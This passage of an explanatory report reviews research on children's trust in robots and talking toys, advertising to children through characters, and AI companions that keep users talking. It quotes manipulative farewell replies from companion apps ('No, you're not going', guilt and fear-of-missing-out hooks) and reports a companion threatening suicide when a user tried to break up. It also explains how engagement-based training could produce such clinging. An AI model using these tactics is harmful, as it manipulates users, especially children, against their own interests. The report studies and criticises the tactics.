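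In the final study, 48 children heard the robots give conflicting names for new objects. From about age 7½, children sided with the mind robot over the heart robot more often than chance. Younger children showed no reliable preference. Another 48 children chose which robot's example to follow in sharing cookies, toys and stickers, and they did not reliably prefer either the mind robot or the heart robot at any age. So a nine-year-old may well separate a toy's warmth from its knowledge, but a six-year-old may not. The children were judging pictures, and they might respond differently to a toy that told them about its own feelings.

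### Agreeing with robots that are plainly wrong

Children in the selective-trust experiments couldn't know the right answer. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when people can see the answer for themselves. They used a method from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people to judge the lengths of lines after several of his collaborators had deliberately given the same wrong answer. Asch's participants gave that wrong answer too on 32% of those trials.

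Vollmer and colleagues tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school in the Plymouth area of England. An experimenter told the children they were taking an eye test. A screen showed one line beside three others, and the child had to say which of the three matched it. Twenty-one children did this alone, and the other 22 each sat at a table with three Nao robots, which were 58 centimeters tall. The robots answered aloud before the child did. On 12 of the 18 trials, all three robots gave the same wrong answer. After answering, a robot sometimes turned and looked at the child for a second and a half.

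Children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots, according to the University of Plymouth, and 74% of the wrong answers they gave with the robots matched the robots' answers. If the scores cover the 12 trials in which the robots answered wrongly, which fits the statistics in the paper, children made an average of between one and two mistakes alone and three with the robots. Two of the three lines in each trial were wrong, so a child picking a wrong line at random would have matched the robots about half the time. The 74% match rate shows that the children were clearly copying, but they still gave the right answer in three out of four trials.

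On the six trials where the robots answered correctly, the children with robots did no worse than those who were alone, so it is unlikely that the robots had merely distracted them.

Of the 60 adults, 20 worked alone, 20 sat with three people who gave wrong answers, and 20 sat with the robots. The human group lowered the adults' accuracy, and 83% of the mistakes in that condition matched the group's answer. Unlike the children, the adults showed no measurable effect from the robots.

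The experiment can't show whether robots have a particular influence on children, because it had no comparison group of children who sat with other children giving wrong answers. Such a group is hard to arrange, since several children would have to act convincingly. Seven-year-olds might have given way to their classmates far more often than to the robots. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the children may have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots in and treated them as fellow participants. They reply that a person or organization is likely to own a robot, so the robot may pass on social pressure indirectly. This reasoning applies fairly well to an AI companion, because a company chose how it talks.

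The experiment also provides little evidence of what the children believed. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which people use others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, in which they go along to fit in. Using a task with an obvious answer is supposed to isolate normative influence, and Asch found that people who wrote their answers privately tended to resist the group. Vollmer and colleagues didn't ask the children for private answers, so some may have seen that the robots were wrong but been reluctant to contradict them.

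### When children challenge a machine's mistakes

Children are more likely to reject a machine's claim when they already know the truth or soon find it out. Stower and colleagues describe an experiment by Weiss and others in an Austrian shopping mall, where a robot gave players aged 6 to 17 a hint during a game. When the hint was wrong, the robot's credibility dropped significantly. Children in the selective-trust experiments could also recognize the errors, because these involved objects that three-year-olds already know, such as a hairbrush.

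Other results are less encouraging. *What? That's Not a Chair!* (Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues, 2019) examined how a robot's factual errors affected the trust of children aged 3 to 5. Stower and colleagues report that its 17 participants did not consistently differ in either kind of trust between a reliable and an unreliable robot. In another study they describe, children either didn't notice a malfunctioning robot's error or didn't care about it. Part of the meta-analysis suggested that a mistake increases competency trust, but that estimate is based on three measurements.

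*Honest machines?*, an article on trustworthy technology for children, reports that preschoolers readily copy a robot's obviously pointless actions, much as they copy a person's. A child can reasonably assume that an adult who adds a needless step has a reason and isn't making a mistake, but the same assumption is riskier with a robot.

A child may notice a robot's error without saying so. Breazeal and colleagues discuss an experiment in which children aged 3 to 6 often touched or spoke to a robot that had answered incorrectly, but nobody analyzed what the children said, so they may have been consoling the robot rather than correcting it. SickKids reports that children tend to be as polite to AI chatbots as they are to people. Selective-trust experiments make disagreement easy because an adult asks the child outright which answer is right. To disagree with a toy during a bedtime chat, the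 child would have to interrupt something they see as a friend.

### Older machines and short meetings

| Study | Children | How they met the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Breazeal and colleagues | 17, aged 3 to 5 | about six minutes with two remotely operated robots |
| Brink and Wellman | 60 and 47, aged 3 | videos of robots or faceless machines |
| Li and Yow | 120, aged 3½ to 5½ | watched one robot or one person |
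| Vollmer and colleagues | 43, aged 7 to 9 | 18 line judgments beside three scripted robots |
| Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi | 287, aged 6 to 9 | pictures and descriptions, mostly over video calls |

None of these children lived with the machine they were judging. Of the 20 studies in the meta-analysis, only two included repeated sessions, and the median session lasted 17 minutes. The excitement of a robot visiting their school could make children more willing to go along with it. A child who talks to a toy every night might trust it less after catching its mistakes, or more after growing fond of it. Stower and colleagues found a hint of lower competency trust in longer sessions, which would fit children noticing more mistakes, but the result was not statistically significant.

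These results also come from older machines. Stower and colleagues last searched for studies in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. In 13 of the 20 studies they included, a person secretly operated the robot, a method called Wizard of Oz. Those experiments are somewhat more relevant to current toys than their dates suggest, because the human operator understood what was happening. But the operators in Breazeal and colleagues' experiment followed a strict script, and Vollmer and colleagues' robots repeated prepared answers whatever the child did. A toy that runs on a language model can offer a new argument when a child objects, and these experiments don't show how children respond to that.

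Fluent language may also change how much of a mind children see in a machine. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression that a mind lies behind coherent, responsive text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They argue that knowing the speaker is a computer may not be enough to dispel this impression. Their review isn't about children. But if they are right, and if Brink and Wellman are right that children consider a machine's past accuracy when it seems to have a mind, then children could come to trust a plain speaker running a language model in a way they didn't trust the sea-urchin machines. Confirming this would require an experiment with such a speaker.

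### Opinions, advice and requests

Children as young as three can treat a talking machine as a source of facts, and they decide how much to believe it based on how accurate it has been. This is a sensible strategy, but they can only judge its accuracy on things they were able to check. Suppose a talking toy is right about cats, colors and the two times table for six months, and then says that a certain brand of sneakers is the best. The child can't tell from its past answers whose interests the recommendation serves, and most children under 7 or 8 don't yet think to ask. None of these experiments tested whether trust carries over from facts to recommendations. Belpaeme, who worked on the Plymouth study, raised the question of what would happen if robots suggested what to buy or think, but the children in that study only judged lines.

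The Plymouth experiment supports a modest precaution for companions that share opinions. The children always answered after the robots, and some of them conformed. A companion could avoid that arrangement, with almost no drawback, by asking what a child thought of a film before giving its own view. The experiment is weaker evidence about a single toy, because the children faced three robots that all agreed. Asch also found that a single dissenter made conformity drop drastically, and a brother or sister in the room might have the same effect.

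Advice is more serious, because children often can't tell that it is bad until they have followed it. The robot in the Austrian mall lost credibility after its hint failed, but only a game was at stake. A child who followed Miko 3's suggestion of jumping from a roof could be badly hurt before learning that it was bad advice. Such advice would be more dangerous from a robot that had been right about homework, because the child would have more reason to trust it. A company therefore can't rely on children to filter out a companion's errors, and has to make sure the advice is safe before a child hears it.

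Even preschoolers were less willing to trust robots that had been wrong, so these experiments don't show that children believe whatever a machine tells them, or that a child would take a companion's word over a parent's. Breazeal and colleagues cite research in which 3- to 5-year-olds preferred to learn from people they knew. That preference should favor parents, but a toy that a child sleeps with also becomes familiar.

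The evidence is thinnest on how children respond to requests. Buying a game, staying up to talk or sharing a secret requires a child to give something up, unlike accepting a made-up name for a plastic blob. At the Boston preschool, the researchers gave each child five stickers to divide between the two dragon robots. The attentive robot received an average of 2.38 stickers and the inattentive one 2.44, although most of the children had just chosen to believe the attentive one.

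## Advertising and selling through a friendly character

Advertisers have used characters to ask children for things since the early days of television, and US regulators have argued for more than fifty years about how much of this to allow.

In *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, Westen (2006) recalls how one psychologist described a young child's view of a cereal commercial. The child hears Tony the Tiger say that he loves the child, that they are friends, and that he wants the child to eat Frosted Flakes and grow up big and strong. An adult sees a company using a cartoon to sell cereal. Other psychologists told the FTC that children aged 3 to 5 thought such characters were real and lived inside the television set.

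A child who likes Tony the Tiger may feel good about any product with Tony on the box, and a child who trusts him may take the sales pitch as advice. A familiar character can also make the pitch harder to recognize, because a child absorbed in a Flintstones cartoon may not notice when it stops and a commercial with Fred begins. Announcing the commercial helps the child notice the change but doesn't stop the child from liking Fred.

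### The rule against host selling

Host selling is advertising in which the character a child is watching or playing with promotes a product. Kunkel (1984), in *Children's understanding of television advertising*, traces the name to early television, when hosts paused their shows, delivered the sponsor's message and carried on without a camera cut.

In February 1970 a campaign group, Action for Children's Television, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US broadcasters, to remove all commercials from children's programs. The FCC's *Notice of Inquiry and Notice of Proposed Rule Making* (1971) opened the question to public comment, but the commission stopped well short of a ban. The FCC's *Children's Television Obligations Of Digital Television Broadcasters* (2000) recounts that a 1974 policy statement described children as more trusting of commercial pitches than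 adults, and said the commission expected broadcasters to stop host selling and separate programs from commercials. A legal article, *Children's Television Act of 1990*, adds that the statement also opposed characters mentioning brands during the program. That practice is the closest television comes to a toy that brings up a product in conversation.

An industry code also banned host selling until an antitrust ruling forced broadcasters to abandon it. By 1984, Kunkel writes, a growing number of stations were showing commercials with characters from the adjoining program. Congress reaffirmed the FCC's policy in the Children's Television Act of 1990. In 2004 the FCC extended it to websites whose addresses appear during children's shows, and the FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children's Television; Cable Operators* (2006) narrowed the extension so that sites could sell character merchandise in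 clearly separate sections. The commission kept the rule on the grounds that children's trust in a character lets advertisers take unfair advantage of them.

The FCC does enforce the policy. Broadcast Law Blog reports a proposed $20,000 fine for a Baltimore station that ran a Hot Wheels commercial during eight showings of the program "Team Hot Wheels". But the policy only keeps a character's ads away from that character's own program, so Fred Flintstone may sell cereal to children alongside a different cartoon. A talking dragon is in effect always in its own show, so its ads can't be kept separate. The FCC's rules also cover television, not apps or toys. The legal scholar Angela Campbell has argued that many videos on YouTube Kids, an app for children aged 5 and under, would break the rules if a television station showed them.

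### Kunkel's experiment

When the FCC adopted its policy, almost nobody had tested whether host selling affects children. *Children and Host-Selling Television Commercials* (Kunkel, 1988) reported the best-known test. The 1984 dissertation gives the full figures for an experiment of the same design, which involved 152 children in Los Angeles, 72 aged 4 or 5 and 80 aged 7 or 8.

Each child watched an 11-minute cartoon, either *The Flintstones* or *The Smurfs*, followed by a 30-second cereal commercial. Half the children saw a commercial with characters from the cartoon they had just watched, and the other half saw the one with characters from the other cartoon. Both commercials appeared in each group, so any difference between the groups came from the pairing, not from one commercial being unusually good.

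An interviewer then gave each child five photographs, one of them from the commercial, and asked the child to retell the cartoon's story. Children passed if they left out the commercial and showed that they knew it didn't belong. Later the interviewer held up the photograph from the commercial and asked directly whether it came from the show, a commercial or something else.

| Measure | Ages 4–5, different characters | Ages 4–5, same characters | Ages 7–8, different characters | Ages 7–8, same characters |
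|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the commercial out of the story | 31% | 24% | 64% | 42% |
| Identified the commercial when asked | 91% | 76% | 97% | 85% |
| Liking for the cereal (1 to 5) | 4.94 | 4.57 | 4.23 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ask their mother for it (1 to 4) | 3.82 | 3.68 | 3.18 | 3.66 |

When the commercial used the same characters as the cartoon, children of both ages were significantly worse at telling the two apart. This confusion arose even though every tape included the network's five-second announcement that the show would be right back. Nearly all the 4- and 5-year-olds could name a commercial when an adult asked, but in the other test most of them still treated it as part of the story.

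The older children's answers about the cereal are more surprising. With different characters, they liked it less than the younger children did, but with the same characters, that difference almost disappeared. A familiar character seems able to cancel whatever skepticism a 7-year-old has begun to develop. The younger children did not like the cereal more with the same characters, but their average was already 4.94 out of 5, which left almost no room for an increase.

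The effect on buying is less certain than the effect on confusion. Averaged over both ages, host selling did not significantly change liking or requests, and it raised the share choosing the advertised brand only from 62% to 67%. The interviewers also knew which tape each child had seen.

Seventeen of the younger children saw the Smurfs cartoon with the Flintstones commercial. Asked to choose a cereal, seven picked the advertised one and eight picked Smurfberry Crunch, which they had not seen advertised in the study. The same thing did not happen with the Flintstones cartoon, so the result may only reflect the Smurfs' popularity in 1984. But if it holds more generally, a company could sell dragon pajamas to a child who loves its AI dragon companion, even if the dragon never mentions them.

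### The rulemaking of 1978

In April 1978 the FTC proposed going much further than the FCC. The proposal would have banned all television advertising to audiences with a significant proportion of children too young to understand selling, initially defined as those under 8. For children aged 8 to 11, it would have banned commercials for the sugary foods most harmful to teeth and made advertisers of other sugary foods pay for health messages. Westen, who ran the proceeding, notes that the FTC also proposed limits on host selling, which got less attention.

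The cereal, sugar, candy, toy and broadcasting industries fought the plan together. Cigarette companies joined them, fearing that they would be next. Opponents raised $16 million, equal to a quarter of the FTC's budget. The Washington Post, usually friendly to the agency, warned that the proposal would make the FTC a "great national nanny". In spring 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, and the agency briefly shut down.

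Congress then took away some of the FTC's powers. A provision still in the U.S. Code forbids the agency from using the unfairness of advertising to children as the basis for a rule in that proceeding or any "substantially similar" one. A spending ban also kept it from starting any new rules against unfair advertising until 1983. The FTC can still sue individual companies for unfair advertising, and the permanent provision does not mention rules based on deception. If the agency tried to ban selling by AI companions as unfair to young children, a court would probably have to decide whether a proceeding about talking toys is "substantially similar" to one about television commercials.

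A ban on advertising to young children faced practical as well as political obstacles. In 1981 the FTC's staff concluded that children of 6 and under cannot understand or evaluate advertising, but that no workable remedy existed. Beales (2004), in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, explains why. A ban covering programs with at least 30% young children in the audience would have affected only one network program, *Captain Kangaroo*. Lowering the threshold to 20% would have brought in 24 programs, but four-fifths of their viewers could then have been people the ban was not meant for. Most of those programs ran on weekend mornings, when young children did only 13% of their viewing.

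Beales, who headed the FTC's consumer protection bureau in 2004, concludes that the agency overreached and should concentrate on practices that parents cannot control. Westen thinks the proceeding failed mainly for political reasons and that the FTC should have pursued one remedy at a time. In an interview with The Capitol Forum, Luke Herrine calls the usual history, which relies heavily on Beales, a myth.

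Whoever is right about 1978, the audience problem is much smaller for a toy. The maker of a talking dragon for ages 3 to 8 knows roughly who is listening and often has the child's age on file. It can turn off selling for that child without changing what any adult hears. The problem remains for general chatbots, which have mixed audiences.

### When a toy's sales pitch is deceptive or unfair

In case-by-case enforcement, the FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and the misleading part is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. When a company targets children, the FTC considers what an ordinary child would understand. It once challenged a commercial in which a toy horse called Nugget stood up by itself, although the real toy fell over. An adult might have suspected a trick, but a child would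 expect the toy to stand.

Suppose the dragon's maker adds a line to its hidden instructions to bring up the five-dollar volcano game whenever a child mentions dinosaurs. The dragon says, "I love the volcano game! You would too." An ordinary 6-year-old would take that for a friend's opinion, not knowing that a company ordered the remark. A child old enough to understand this might well respond differently if they knew, so the case for calling it deception is fairly strong. The company could answer that parents make the purchase and know who made the dragon. Westen rejects this argument because it treats deceiving a child as acceptable whenever the child has a parent.

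The case gets weaker if the dragon adds, "The company that made me sells it." The statement is true, and many 6-year-olds would want the game just as much after hearing it.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. If the child begs for the game and a parent knowingly pays five dollars, an unfairness claim would be hard to win because the parent could have said no. If the dragon unlocks the game when the child says "yes" and charges the credit card on file, the claim is much stronger.

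In the early 1990s, the FTC brought cases over television commercials that urged children to telephone Santa Claus, Popeye or the Easter Bunny. The calls typically cost $2 for the first minute and 45 cents for each further minute, so a ten-minute call would have added $6.05 to the family's phone bill. The FTC alleged that this was unfair because parents could not decline or control the charges. Its later rule bans advertising such numbers to children under 12, except for genuine educational services.

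Purchases inside apps led to the same complaint two decades later. Apple agreed in January 2014 to refund at least $32.5 million for charges that children had run up without their parents' consent, and Google agreed that September to refund at least $19 million. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million for refunds after the FTC alleged that confusing buttons caused accidental purchases and that children could buy the game's currency without a parent's approval. The order, which the FTC made final in March 2023, forbids Epic from charging people without their affirmative consent or locking the accounts of customers who dispute a charge.

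In all these cases, the FTC objected to how the company collected payment. Asking a parent before each charge would have resolved most of the complaint, even if the Santa character had described toys for the whole call.

An FTC proposal from July 2026 could apply to the sales pitch itself. According to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), the FTC wants to treat AI developers as likely to be deceiving users when they steer a model's answers toward goals users don't expect without disclosing it. A secret instruction to promote the volcano game seems to fit that description. Keith Fentonmiller, who wrote the article, objects that steering is a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. His objection is serious when the steering concerns religion or politics, but weaker for a sales pitch, because US courts give commercial speech less protection and allow the government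 to ban advertising that is more likely to deceive than inform.

### Pressure to buy in children's apps

Apps for young children already use characters to sell. Meyer and colleagues examined 135 apps for children aged 5 and under and reported in 2019 that 95% contained at least one type of advertising. Their definition of advertising included familiar commercial characters (42% of apps) and glimpses of features available only in a paid version (46%), so the 95% doesn't mean that nearly every app interrupted play with commercials. In one app, *Doctor Kids*, a cartoon character cried if the child left the shop without buying anything.

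A 2022 study by Radesky and colleagues examined the apps used by 160 children aged 3 to 5. It found designs that pushed children to keep playing, watch advertisements or buy, including pressure from characters, invented time limits, obstacles to leaving and attractive rewards. Children whose parents had less education tended to play apps with more of these features. Both studies describe what the apps contain but don't measure how much any feature led children to buy. They do show that developers were using crying characters to sell things before language models could generate the dialogue.

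### Whether labels can work

On September 14, 2023, the FTC published a staff paper on stealth advertising, which blends into entertainment or lessons. The staff recommended keeping advertising clearly separate from other content and giving disclosures aloud and on screen when a product appears. They also proposed a common icon, lessons for children and adults, and controls on platforms. The Toy Association's *FTC Releases Staff Recommendations on 'Stealth Advertising'* (2023) notes that the commissioners voted unanimously to release the paper but enacted no new policy. The campaign group Fairplay (2023) nevertheless called the advice to keep advertising separate from other content a major shift.

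FTC staff did not expect disclosures to help younger children much, as the advertising agencies' association notes (4A's, *FTC releases new staff perspective paper on harms to kids and teens*, 2023). Staff had reached the same conclusion in 1981, because a child who doesn't understand advertising won't understand a warning about it. How much a label can help older children depends on what the companion is selling and how.

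A companion without a screen, such as a plush dragon, has to label a product mention aloud. Even a label as plain as "The people who made me want you to buy this" would be of little use to most children under 7 or 8, who do not yet understand that advertising is meant to persuade them. It could help children between 8 and 12 if the companion says it just before the pitch, since reminders have prompted 9- and 10-year-olds to argue with commercials. Teenagers will understand the label, but they may still like whatever the companion says it likes.

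A paid upgrade that unlocks affection is a different problem. For example, a dragon character might call the child its best friend only on the premium plan. A 12-year-old can see and understand the price, but the prospect of losing a friend's warmth pushes the child to pay, and a label doesn't reduce that pressure at any age. The sensible limit is not to sell affection to minors at all.

Children may use gems to buy virtual gifts, such as a hat for the dragon. A label showing the price in dollars would help many children over 8 see what the hat costs. It is harder to explain in a label that the dragon gets nothing out of the hat, especially if the dragon has just said that its head is cold.

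**Telling the child to ask a parent** guards against payments the parent hasn't approved, but it also enlists the child to sell the product to the parent. Peggy Charren of Action for Children's Television complained in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Children + TV Ads* that advertisers were using the child as a "surrogate salesman". A label can work here even for a 4-year-old's toy, because the parent reads it. A parent who received the message "the dragon recommended this game to your child twice today" would know where the sudden interest in volcanoes came from. But the parent would still have to refuse a child who has already been persuaded, so it would be better for the company to offer the game directly to the parent, without using the dragon.

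Some AI companies have begun to set their own limits. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it said it would not show them to users who reported being under 18 or whom its software predicted to be under 18. It also said advertisements would not influence the chatbot's answers. The second promise matters more for a toy company, because a character that carries no outside advertising can still recommend its maker's other products.

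## Keeping a child in the conversation and bringing the child back

A company can profit from longer conversations even if its companion never mentions a product, because families keep paying for things their children keep using. The company's interest conflicts most plainly with the child's when the child wants to stop.

### How a companion holds on

Suppose a seven-year-old says good night to a talking dragon, and the dragon answers that it will be lonely until morning. The child feels guilty about saying goodbye because leaving seems to hurt a friend, and so stays to comfort the dragon. The dragon could instead use a hook, such as "Wait, I haven't told you my secret," which the child can only learn by staying. Fear of missing out works in a similar way, except that the child stands to lose an event or a prize. For example, the dragon might say that its egg will hatch tonight and only children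 who are there will see it.

Other techniques bring the child back later. If a companion gives out a rare sticker on some days and nothing on others, the child can't tell from a few empty days that the stickers have stopped, so it always seems worth checking again. Slot machines use the same kind of unpredictable reward. A streak counts how many days in a row the child has visited and resets to zero after a missed day. By day 40, the child may open the app mainly to avoid losing the streak. A notification interrupts a child who isn't using the companion, and the message "I miss you" adds guilt.

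Young adults have described romantic companions using several of these techniques. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun such relationships between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also took part in a diary study. One man told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it now wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Another companion sent a woman notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend in another city, asking "Hey, where are you?" and why she was with someone else. The researchers found some participants through public posts about their relationships, so the interviews can't show how common such messages are.

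To leave a conversation, a child has to remember that it is bedtime, ignore what the dragon is offering and switch to something duller. This takes the same executive functions that children need to apply what they know about advertising, and those functions keep developing through adolescence. With a streak, the child also has to weigh losing it tonight against being tired tomorrow, and a young child may sincerely believe that the dragon will be lonely. These are good reasons to expect such techniques to work better on children than on adults, but they are inferences from general child development. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, describe the data on children who form relationships with AI as scarce.

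A parent often ends a four-year-old's session, so a hook such as a promised secret doesn't necessarily lengthen the conversation. But it may leave the parent with a child desperate to hear the secret.

### The farewell study

The most detailed evidence concerns goodbyes. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and among some of the longest, more than half contained one.

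The researchers then audited six popular companion apps, collecting 200 of each app's replies to a goodbye. OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated the users and made small talk for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none in 200 replies. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and unlike the others it sold no premium extras at the time. It differs from the other apps in too many ways to show which difference explains the result, but it shows that a companion app can operate without these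 tactics.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six categories. The rarest, at 3.2%, was carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye. They tested the other five in an experiment with 1,161 US adults, who each chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. The software then prompted participants to say goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of the five tactics. Participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

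| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
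| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |

The audit shares, including the sixth category, add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 adults each read and rated a single exchange. The plain reply in that experiment was "Okay. That's all for now."

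All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than a plain goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues report that messages increased by up to 14 times, a figure that is so large partly because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost none. The most effective tactic added about 80 seconds. That is a short delay, but a child could meet the same tactic every night. The software also told participants when to say goodbye, and people with their own reason to leave might have been harder to keep.

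The researchers classed the most effective message as fear of missing out, but it worked by making people curious. Every participant in that group whose continued conversation the researchers read showed curiosity. The other tactics worked partly by making people angry. Angry people sent more messages and wrote more words but didn't stay longer, which is consistent with a quick retort before leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people continued.

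Many participants stayed out of politeness. In the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, about three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One person whose companion had just described grabbing their arm offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". A child who has learned not to walk off while someone is talking might stay for the same reason.

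Another experiment, with 1,160 adults, compared goodbyes after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. The hook worked equally well after both, so it doesn't depend on a long acquaintance. Guilt may well depend on one, and a 15-minute chat with an unfamiliar AI companion is a weak test of whether guilt would keep a child talking to a toy they have slept beside for a year.

All the participants in these experiments were adults, and De Freitas and colleagues call for research on adolescents. The experiments make it likely that hooks would also keep a child in the conversation longer, but they can't show how much longer.

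### What teenagers write about leaving

Accounts that appear to come from teenagers do mention guilt. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied overreliance on companion chatbots through Reddit posts. They used keywords to narrow 895,600 posts from 260 communities to 9,884. A language model then estimated which of these came from people aged 13 to 17, using clues such as a stated age or a mention of teachers. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95% of the model's teenage labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts by teenagers.

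After further filtering, the researchers had 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped quotations with similar meanings. Two of the researchers then reviewed the groups and arranged 53 topics into seven themes. A post could belong to more than one.

| Theme | Posts |
|---|---|
| Costs of dependence, such as guilt, stigma, neglected schoolwork and loss of control | 1,730 |
| AI as emotional support that is always available | 1,553 |
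| Dependence that changes relationships and wellbeing | 844 |
| Characters that fall back on romantic, sexual or gendered scripts | 801 |
| Roleplay that affects identity, memory and emotions | 664 |
| Updates, subscriptions and data practices that affect attached users | 584 |
| Adolescents' vulnerability to attachment, and their reactions to restrictions | 401 |

One user described a character that seemed upset whenever the user planned to be away. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot wasn't real. Others said they gave up sleep or chose the chatbot over studying for an exam. Many also found the companion valuable, for example as a way to practice telling a crush how they felt.

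These posts can't show how common dependence is. The keyword search favored posts that combined attachment with distress or overuse with recovery, which likely helps explain why the costs of dependence form the largest theme. The posts also can't show what caused the problems. Using a companion may have made a teenager lonely, loneliness may have led the teenager to use one, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow teenagers of known age over time, ideally from before they started using a companion. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge these limits. The posts do show that knowing a companion is artificial doesn't always prevent guilt about leaving it.

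### How clinging can arise without an author

De Freitas and colleagues could see what the apps replied but not why, and they leave open whether anyone designed the replies. A companion could discourage users from leaving even if the company never wrote any lines for that purpose.

One reason a companion may resist a goodbye is that language models learn from human writing, in which devoted friends and lovers often protest at a parting. If a model's hidden instructions are to play a character who adores the user, it is likely to say "Don't go" when the user tries to leave. Sometimes a user, rather than the company, creates the character. One woman whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed tried to break up with a companion that another user had based on a book character with a mental illness, and the companion threatened to kill itself.

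Product testing can also lead a companion to prolong conversations. Suppose a company gives two versions of its dragon to 10,000 children each and keeps the version that has longer conversations. That version is slightly more likely to ask a question after a child says "good night", and the company uses it as the starting point for the next test. After a dozen rounds, the dragon may ask a question almost every time a child tries to leave, though nobody at the company decided that it should.

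Reinforcement learning can have the same result inside the model. In this kind of training, a program scores the model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If a reply to "good night" earned one point for each message the user sent afterward, a plain goodbye would earn 0.23 points and the hook 3.60, based on the averages in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. Even a reply in which the companion grabs the user's arm would earn 1.59, because an angry message counts as much as a happy one.

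A company could score replies by long-term loyalty instead. That would probably discourage threats and neediness, since adults who read such replies were much more inclined to stop using the app. But the hook barely changed that inclination, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than a plain reply. Training for loyalty could remove threats and neediness but leave the hook, the most effective tactic, in place. Nothing in the audit shows that any of the five companies trained its models this way, but a company that measures success by time spent should check how its companion has learned to respond when a child says goodnight.

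### Ways to let a child go

Researchers know much less about remedies than about tactics. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that for most risks, researchers had only proposed safeguards. Few had built any, and fewer had tested them. Many of the tests measured whether the technology worked, but not whether it protected anyone.

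A plain goodbye has the best evidence because it was the comparison condition in the farewell experiments. Adults who received one left after about 16 seconds. It is also feasible, since Flourish did it 200 times out of 200. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companions, includes a conversation in which a general-purpose Google model also let a user leave without pressure. "Good night, sleep well" is warm enough for a child, and the company loses only the extra use. But requiring a plain goodbye only helps a child who tries to leave, and most of the real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined contained no farewell.

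Natural stopping points could help. When the story is over, a dragon companion can say "The end" and wait, without starting another story or asking what the child wants to do next. Chen and Hiniker describe a man who felt better after telling his companion that he was down. The conversation could have ended there, but the companion asked him to say more about how he felt now and offered to keep sweet-talking him. Chen and Hiniker, like Namvarpour and colleagues, worry about companions that keep inventing reasons to continue, but neither study tested a companion that stopped.

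Session limits are an appealing option for young children because they don't rely on the child's self-control, but they are a poor substitute for a plain goodbye. The hook worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15, so a dragon limited to short sessions could still make each one hard to end. A strict limit may also push an attached teenager to find a way around it. One Reddit user who could not bear to wait for a service to come back built a replacement with an AI coding tool.

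Break reminders depend more on the child. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, note that Character.AI added hourly warnings only after a teenager's suicide. California law now requires regular reminders for minors, and the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code suggests nudging children to take breaks. A reminder may help a child who has lost track of time. It is less useful to a teenager who already knows an exam is close and keeps chatting anyway. A six-year-old would have to understand the message, believe it and act on it while the companion was still talking. For children that young, a companion that ends the conversation itself is better than one that suggests a break.

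Turning off notifications is simpler. A child can still talk to the dragon at any time but isn't called back to it while playing outside. None of the studies here is a trial comparing children with and without notifications, so the benefit is unmeasured. But a child loses almost nothing when a toy stops sending messages saying it misses them, so a company can make this change without waiting for a trial. It can drop streaks and surprise rewards for returning for the same reason. Useful messages, such as low-battery warnings, can go to a parent.

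### When the companion itself disappears

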